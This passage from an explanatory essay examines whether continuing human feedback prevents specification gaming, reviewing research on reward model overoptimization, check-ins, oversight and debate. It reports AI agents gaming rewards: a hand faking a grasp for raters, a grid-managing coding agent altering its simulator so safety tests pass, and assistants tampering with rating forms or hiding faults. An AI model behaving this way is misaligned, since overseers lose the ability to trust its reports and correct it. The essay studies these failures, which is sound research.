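The participants' comments are more informative than the points. One noticed that their criterion for organisation was also leading the model to correct grammar, and decided to limit it to structure. Another said that grading with a new rubric straight away exposed its flaws. A third said that creating their own rubric before grading "helps me continually clarify exactly what aspects I want to evaluate". This is about as close as any participant in these experiments came to describing what Knox and colleagues had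 hoped for. But it is one volunteer's impression, in a study with no comparison group, and it describes writing and grading together. We can't tell whether writing alone would have helped, or whether this person would have learned as much by marking up a few texts without a rubric.

The process was also tiring. One participant felt overwhelmed by having to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time, and another found it a burden to keep switching between teacher and editor. Someone who will grade hundreds of essays may think this is worth the trouble, but a teacher with one week off in October may prefer to turn down a few bad proposals.

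## Does feedback avoid specification gaming?

Turning down bad proposals also seems to deal with loopholes. Suppose the teacher's rubric gives points for hours outdoors, and the assistant plans a week of queuing for buses, which earns full points. The teacher would get that week after only writing the rubric, but would reject the plan if they saw it first.

In training, however, a person's disapproval usually reaches the agent only through a reward model, which is also a specification, though people write it with examples instead of formulas. The model will give wrong scores to some behaviour that nobody has judged, and an agent that searches for high scores tends to find behaviour that the model overrates.

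Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If the longer answer was better in every comparison used to train a reward model, the model may learn that longer is always better. The agent then writes longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping anyone. Nobody asked for long answers, and the reward model contains no explicit rule about length that someone could delete.

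A reward model trained on feedback may wrongly predict what a rater would say, or the rater may approve of behaviour they would reject if they understood it better. Krakovna and colleagues list both as ways learned rewards lead to specification gaming. More judgments from the same rater can correct the model's wrong predictions, but the rater will probably keep approving behaviour they misunderstand.

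### A hand in front of the ball

The researchers who trained the backflipping robot also found a case where raters approved of the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The reward model correctly predicted the raters' preferences, so thousands more comparisons from the same camera angle would not have helped. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for raters to judge depth.

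Language models fooled raters early on too. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Irving recalled that in his first experiments with human feedback at OpenAI, raters thought long answers sounded more intelligent. The model therefore always used as many words as its word limit allowed, and it chose longer words to make the text longer still. Once the researchers corrected for length, much of the apparent improvement disappeared.

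Irving suggested pointing the problem out to raters or covering it in their instructions. That would put part of the goal back into writing. It also requires someone to notice the trick, which the raters who fell for it are unlikely to do.

### Paying a dog to walk in circles

People can also judge every action sensibly and still teach the wrong behaviour. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by staying on a path and out of a garden. Participants watched each possible move on a small grid and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with 0 meaning they did nothing.

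The researchers then added up the feedback for a dog that walks partway along the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to where it started. The total was +1.20 on average, because the praise for walking on the path outweighed the punishment for entering the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. A dog that cared only about total reward could therefore earn more by repeating this loop forever than by entering the house.

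In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave feedback that was positive in total when the dog walked the loop on the last day. The researchers had fixed the dogs' movements in advance, so the study shows only that a learner could have exploited the feedback, since none had the chance to.

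Ho and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning treats praise as a reward to collect, while most participants seemed to use it as a comment, meaning "that was the right move". *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, a later journal article by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, states this conclusion in its title. A system that understood praise as a comment would learn the route to the house from the same feedback.

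The people who designed rewards for Hungry Thirsty made much the same mistake when they scored how good each situation was and forgot that the scores would add up. Giving feedback instead of writing a reward doesn't on its own prevent this mistake. Comparing whole walks might prevent it, since anyone would prefer the walk that ends at the house, but comparing clips a second or two long might not, because a clip of the dog on the path looks fine by itself.

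### What happens when the feedback stops

Defenders of feedback can reply that further feedback can close these loopholes. A written reward stays the same until its author revises it, but a rater who keeps watching the agent can mark a new trick as bad soon after it appears. Krakovna and colleagues likewise say that additional feedback can correct errors in reward models.

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so rater error played no part. The agents did poorly. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The early comparisons had covered only the behaviour of an untrained agent, so the reward model had captured only part of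 the goal.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a harder test on nine games. They froze reward models from successful training runs with 6,800 comparisons each and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents should have had an advantage, because their reward model was fully trained from the start.

| Games | Frozen reward model, compared with continuing feedback |
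|---|---|
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Much worse |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest | Not significantly better |

In the three games with much worse results, the agents found loopholes that dramatically raised their predicted reward while their actual scores collapsed. When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw predicted reward rise while performance fell, but only temporarily. They found persistent gaming only when they had frozen the feedback.

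This is the best early evidence for the reply, but it also shows a limit. The frozen reward models had learned from every correction in a full training run, and new agents still found ways to exploit them, probably by reaching situations that the original agents never had. If so, continuing feedback can keep an agent away from the loopholes it encounters without making the reward model safe to give to another agent. This counts against Leike and colleagues' hope of reusing reward models with more capable agents.

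In most of these experiments, a program with access to the game's score gave the feedback instead of a person. When Ibarz and colleagues used human raters, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. Part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge arose because the raters penalised dying and the game's score doesn't. But raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The raters gave feedback throughout, but this didn't correct the way they rated.

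### When a higher score means a worse answer

Gao and colleagues measured how far an agent can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Using people to judge the results would have required very many judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised answers to score well on a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

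The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling. A language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers become less like the ones the model would normally give. Researchers measure this difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. For best-of-n sampling,

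KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of KL and find that the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

α sets how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit turns into harm. An average answer from the original model scores 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β.

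To see what the curve means, suppose an assistant drafts n holiday plans and shows the teacher the one its reward model likes best. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the plan the teacher sees would have these average scores:

| Plans drafted | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0.00 |

The reward model's top-scoring plan out of 22,000 is worse than its top-scoring plan out of 147, and its top-scoring plan out of 24 million is no better than a plan the assistant wrote at the first attempt. Yet the plan chosen from 24 million has the highest score. Optimizing past the point where the plans are best is called *overoptimization*, and someone who looked only at the reward model's scores wouldn't notice it.

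The formula has some predictive power. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve with a logarithm in it:

R = d(α − β log d)

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could optimise against them further before results got worse. Reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting preferences when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A common safeguard, penalising the agent for moving away from its original behaviour, helped no more than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

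Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. This somewhat eases the worry that more capable systems find more loopholes, but it comes from only two models, both from 2022. They didn't think their models were powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for models that are.

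### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Why should the true score fall, instead of just levelling off? Gao and colleagues consider random noise first. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Picking plans with high scores then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and on average

true gain = apparent gain × V / (V + N)

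where V is the variance of the true scores, a measure of how widely they spread, and N is the variance of the errors. If V is 3 and N is 1, a plan that scores 4 points above average is really only 3 points better. The teacher will be a little disappointed, but a higher-scoring plan is still a better bet than a lower-scoring one. Noise like this can't make the curve turn down.

Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mostly from answers unlike any in the training data, such as ones much longer than any the raters compared. Fresh feedback should help with those, because raters can compare them and the reward model can learn from the results, but it should help less with ordinary noise.

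They worked out how much fresh feedback could be worth. Suppose an agent covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With made-up values of α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, one long round doesn't raise the score. Two rounds raise it to about 2.6 and four raise it to about 5.1, though the agent ends up just as far from where it started. The benefit can't grow forever, since Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. They left testing the two assumptions to later researchers.

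Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a controlled benchmark called AlpacaFarm. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. But with some ways of choosing the agent's starting point for each round, the agent often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Fresh feedback therefore can't always undo what an agent learned from an earlier reward model, even if the new one is more accurate.

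### Removing the reward model, or giving it more data

Another possible fix is to use methods that skip the reward model and adjust a language model directly to fit people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods overoptimize too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits the results well, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true score. Correcting for answer length, the best-known loophole, didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

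Collecting more comparisons before training does help, but slowly. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for how their curves changed with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma), and people make M comparisons. If every answer is relevant to the request, the average gain can't exceed

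σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2M))

Data imposes this limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. Even someone who learned everything about those answers could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. With 600 comparisons, the ceiling is about 3.8 standard deviations above average. With 300,000 comparisons, which is 500 times as much data, the ceiling is about 5.2, or about 37 percent higher.

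Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99 percent of the variation, while growth in line with M explained only 57 percent. Log M fitted that model's results almost as well as its square root, so the exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow.

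The formula also implies that agents should stop at a KL divergence from their original behaviour that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many comparisons justify only about twice the divergence.

However, the proof assumes that people choose what to compare without knowing how good the answers are. It doesn't cover raters who keep comparing the agent's latest answers, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. Their ceiling is therefore an argument against collecting one huge set of comparisons in advance, but it doesn't show how much continuing feedback could achieve.

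All these curves also leave out one of the two sources of error, the raters' own mistakes. The gold model's scores are treated as the truth, so they can't be wrong the way human raters are when they approve of a fake grasp or are impressed by long words. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. With real raters, the true score could start to fall even when the reward model predicts their judgments perfectly.

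### Nine robots that scored well

Developers can also keep revising a written reward instead of fitting a reward model, and language models now do much of the revising. In *iterative reward design*, a language model proposes reward functions as code, an algorithm trains an agent on each one, a judge or a test evaluates the agents, and the language model revises the best reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark for comparing such methods on simulated robots. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Most methods ran five rounds of eight rewards, training 40 agents per search.

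The loop is good at raising scores. In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot that had to press a button. The agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 percent, and the model then revised the best reward. To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task as they expected).

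The clearest failures came from a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75 percent of the available score on the benchmark's reward function, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. The researchers then programmed two robots by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned comparable scores. The fault was therefore in the benchmark's reward, which people had written before the revising began.

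In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The agent scored low on a separate measure of what patients would prefer.

An unnatural solution can be a good one. AlphaGo's move 37 would have scored low on a naturalness scale. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on the same spectrum as the flipped block and say there is no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad. The raters had the same difficulty. On clips that both saw, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. If people disagree about how a robot should do something, feedback from different people will close different loopholes.

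The two correlations in the rating study come from only 24 and 17 shared clips, and both raters had worked on the paper. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, or 15 percent, had low naturalness ratings. The researchers had picked clips to cover a range of scores, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such robots misbehave, and it is even weaker evidence of how often language models game tests in ordinary use.

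The benchmark doesn't test whether people can close loopholes by watching, because no person gave feedback during the search in the main comparison. The rewards were revised using the benchmark's score, training statistics or an AI model's judgments. The ratings suggest that a person's feedback would have helped with the humanoid. Of 73 naturalness ratings on the walking and crawling tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one. An AI judge may be a poor substitute as agents improve. For low-scoring agents, Claude Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark's scores as people's ratings were, but for high-scoring agents they were almost twice as far away as people's.

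A person watching the robot arm might not have helped, because force doesn't show up on video. In the tasks where a robot assisted a patient, raters gave an average completion score of 0.45, compared with the benchmark's 0.24, partly because they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. As with the hand in front of the ball, more ratings of the same videos wouldn't have fixed this. The raters needed to see a force measurement, which required someone to decide in advance to measure force.

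## Can corrections arrive in time?

Iterative supervision depends on people noticing an error while they can still undo it. Someone watching a real robot arm might stop it only after it has hurt the patient, even with a force reading on the screen. The teacher can reject a bad plan without losing anything, but once the assistant has bought nonrefundable tickets, a complaint can only improve the next holiday.

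### Leaving out half of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what a system does between corrections. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The system receives a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and it gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as the resources allow.

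In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Their utility, which measures how good an outcome is for them, is the sum of these four values. The squares of the values can total at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the system starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero. With made-up starting values, it could take this route:

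| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first because revenue and engagement start low. After the midpoint, it reduces diversity and well-being by more than it adds elsewhere. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only the proxy would think the system was steadily improving. Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves have the same shape.

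The floor of zero keeps the final loss small here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss from a fixed, incomplete proxy becomes unlimited under two conditions, as Hadfield-Menell warned it could. Changing the world far enough in any direction must always become impossible or undesirable, and the missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Choosing different attributes for the proxy or a different optimisation algorithm doesn't prevent this.

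### Changing the proxy along the way

Because the designers could have stopped at the midpoint, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add regular check-ins, at which the person can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. Check-ins alone provide no guarantee, because between two of them the system might ruin an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only safe choice is therefore to switch the system off immediately.

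The result improves if the system is *efficient*, taking from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the others. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*. An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility a small increase in it adds, relative to the resources the increase uses. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's current value. At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' proxy was the right one. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and pursuing the proxy further would not raise utility.

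If the proxy mentions the most sensitive attributes and values them as the person does, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises utility, as long as the system stays close enough to its starting point. This gives a condition on the size of each step:

top speed of the system × time between check-ins ≤ distance within which the proxy is reliable

A system that works ten times as fast therefore needs ten times as many check-ins. If the recommender adds 1 to revenue and engagement each week, designers who check weekly can stop it after four weeks, when utility is 20, but those who first check after six weeks find that utility has fallen back to 16.

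The person also has to see the whole state of the world at each check-in, including everything the proxy omits, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The designers left out well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, and for the same reason they may not see it falling. But noticing a decline doesn't require an exact figure. The teacher can tell that their week is miserable without being able to score it.

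Steady improvement can also stop well short of the best result. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 1 and 9.85, for a utility of 12.85, and the proxy can include only two. Three attributes tie for most sensitive, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can still reach the best state if the system can hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. At each check-in, the person pairs the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one. The attributes move to (7, 1, 1, 7), then (5, 5, 1, 7), then (5, 5, 5, 5), and utility rises from 12.85 to 16, 18 and 20. But it is hard for a system to hold the other attributes constant when it has no information about what they are.

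Two features of the model make correction easier than it often is. First, the designers in the recommender example can always repair the damage by including diversity and well-being in the next proxy. Second, the person's utility function never changes. They know what they want but can't state all of it at once, unlike a teacher who is still deciding between quiet and company.

### Four million answers

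In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a very capable agent's objective would need an impractical amount of information at the start to make later corrections unnecessary. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

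They define catastrophe by comparing two machines. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world to do so, probably with terrible results. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels, so the danger comes from competent pursuit of the wrong reward.

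In the simplest version of their proof, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The objective therefore needs to rank a safe outcome highest whatever turns out to be possible, like a holiday plan with a fallback for every hotel that might be full. The information it needs about the designer's wishes is at least

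bits ≥ D / p

where p is the chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Gao and colleagues used for how far an agent had moved from its original behaviour. It compares how often the designer wants a safe outcome with how often an arbitrary objective would produce one.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and the designer would accept a safe outcome half the time. D is then about 4 bits. If the agent can bring about any given outcome only one time in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure could be far higher. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome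 might take terabytes, and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The bound applies to learned rewards because it is on information about what the designer wants, whether that information comes as code, a constitution or a set of comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about someone's wishes than their answers supplied.

The most questionable assumption is that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. A person who knows that the teacher hated one crowded resort can guess what the teacher would think of another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes in which every member is equally good. They argue that the number stays enormous if similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances. But even this version assumes that nothing learned about one group applies to another. The case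 for feedback depends on networks generalising between groups, and the proof doesn't show that they can't.

Limiting the agent's capability helps because a weaker agent can't reach the extreme outcomes that the objective wrongly ranks highest. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that couldn't alter the simulator might have had to improve the code.

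They prove that however little information an objective contains, there can be an objective and a limit on optimisation that together let an agent do better than one with no information. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. The law doesn't specify the right limit, and a limited agent may never find the cure for cancer.

The proof assumes that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover objectives that people update later. Someone who can answer questions afterwards doesn't need to prepare for all the outcomes that turned out to be impossible. In the example above, the same argument would then require only about 4 bits. The person would still have to review almost 700 random proposals for an even chance of seeing a safe outcome, and recognise it before the agent acted. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual updating as a remedy, but leave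 open when it would be enough.

### Faults that nobody marks down

People can correct only the errors they notice, and training on their approval may make errors harder to notice. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) compares this training to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers are no better off, and the company can no longer tell what to fix.

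Training on human feedback likewise removes behaviour that looks bad to raters and keeps whatever they overlook. This selection happens even if the system isn't clever and doesn't want to deceive anyone. Wentworth's example is the simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball.

Training can raise the share of faults that are hidden even if it creates no new ones. Suppose an assistant's plans contain 100 faults, and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 72 of the visible faults and none of the hidden ones. Raters overlook 20 of the 28 that remain, so the hidden share has risen from 20 percent to 71 percent. The plans are much better, but a clean-looking plan is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Wentworth's argument is stronger when training also creates hidden faults, as it did when the hand learned to block the camera's view because doing so earned approval.

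Wentworth also describes faults that people miss because they don't know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Asking also doesn't help if the person can't assess the answer. A medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder couldn't easily tell who was right if two advisers disagreed about whether a strange powder would explode. Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the harm took decades to show.

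Wentworth thinks alignment is especially unsuited to trial and error because, unlike in most engineering, people don't start out knowing what they want. The teacher has a similar problem. If the assistant measures success by whether the teacher says they have worked out what they want, it can succeed by persuading them. But the teacher can also learn from trying things, as the writers who rejected several drafts did. Wentworth's point is most convincing when the same system helps form the goal and then asks the person to judge the result.

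### Enough attempts before the deadline

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing. Ngo argued that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, and that the net effect might be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, so extra research on feedback would rarely make the difference. This reply gives researchers a reason to work on something else, but it doesn't show that feedback can't help. Wentworth put the probability that relying on iteration fails for very advanced AI close to 1, and supported this mainly with analogies like those above.

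Byrnes, who criticised Silver and Sutton's adjustable rewards, commented that the real problem is irreversible catastrophe. Iteration may eventually find a solution, but it has to do so before people run out of attempts. Although slow progress in AI allows more attempts than a sudden jump, it doesn't remove the deadline, and the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. Wentworth agreed.

Max Harms, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, describes the most careful version of small, reversible steps. Developers start with an AI they can more or less control and train it to prefer low-impact actions and fixable mistakes, to accept being shut down, and to report its own faults. Specialists examine its internal workings, and others set traps to see what it does when it seems unwatched. Harms gives rough odds of disaster from three sources: 25 percent from a jump in capability, 50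 percent from deception, and 70 percent from confusion about what the developers are aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.11

Harms would call the attempt reckless at those odds, but doesn't think anyone has shown that it must fail. Wentworth answered that this training rewards an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for faults, which may be easier than actually searching. Harms compared this to testing a student's algebra. A student might pass any one test without knowing algebra, but one who passes many different tests probably knows some. Wentworth doubts that people draw the right conclusions from such indirect evidence, since they are often mistaken about what they are measuring. They disagree partly about whether behaviour can reveal a motive, and the comparison with algebra is weakest there, because a student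 who only pretends to like algebra can still get every answer right.

### Approval before action

When an action could cause damage that nobody can undo, the person has to judge the proposed action instead of its result. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) applies this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Before granting the wish, the genie could have asked whether he meant food as well.

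*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why some outside help is necessary. Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Whatever learning method it uses, it can't find out on its own which is which without risking permanent loss. In the paper's solution, the agent asks a mentor whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen, and the mentor shows it what to do. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero over time, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

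The proof assumes that the agent can tell which situations are similar and that what it learns in one applies to others, though less reliably the more they differ. It also guarantees only that the agent will match the mentor. Learning can be very slow. Over T steps, the bound on the total shortfall grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, the bound on the average shortfall over a million steps is about 0.03 per step with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. Describing a holiday takes more than ten dimensions, so an assistant would need to know in advance which of them matter.

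Developers can also use approval during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything it leads to, including a successful trick several steps later. *MONA* (2025) introduces a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that trains each action only on the reward for that step. Part of this reward is an overseer's judgment of how good the action looks for the long term. David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the rest mostly measures outcomes, so it is often zero for intermediate steps.

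Suppose an assistant can either research hotels or change the teacher's rating form so that a blank answer counts as five stars. Research leads to a rating of 4 and tampering to 5, so ordinary training favours tampering. If an overseer gives research an approval of 1 and tampering −1, this method favours research, because it doesn't use the later rating to train the earlier step.

Silver and Sutton want the opposite, a reward based on measured results. Training on results can teach an agent to produce them in ways nobody would have approved. But training on an overseer's foresight gives no credit for a good move that the overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37, and it still rewards a harmful move that looks sensible.

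### Help for the person who judges

All these methods work better if the overseer judges well, and AI can help with that. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from its Gemini models' answers. People and an AI checker each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, with 71.3 percent accuracy to the AI's 60.5 percent. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

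Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when raters could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Adding its reasoning and verdict cancelled the benefit, because raters followed the AI when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

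Another approach is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They designed the experiment so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for a right or wrong answer, didn't help. Accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

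This is some evidence against Wentworth's medieval lord example, since people without the background knowledge did learn from opposing arguments. But with only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time, and people were still wrong more than 40% of the time. In Jain and colleagues' study, a one-round debate between two versions of the AI's reasoning didn't improve on unaided judgment.

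Replacing the person with a weaker AI judge gives mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall may be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an AI critic commented on a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems before a weaker model judged them. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

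These experiments all used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether the help had worked. They show that AI can help people notice a false statement or a faulty program before anyone acts on it. But there is no known answer to whether a quiet week would suit the teacher, so an adviser that changed the teacher's mind might have corrected a mistake or merely been persuasive.
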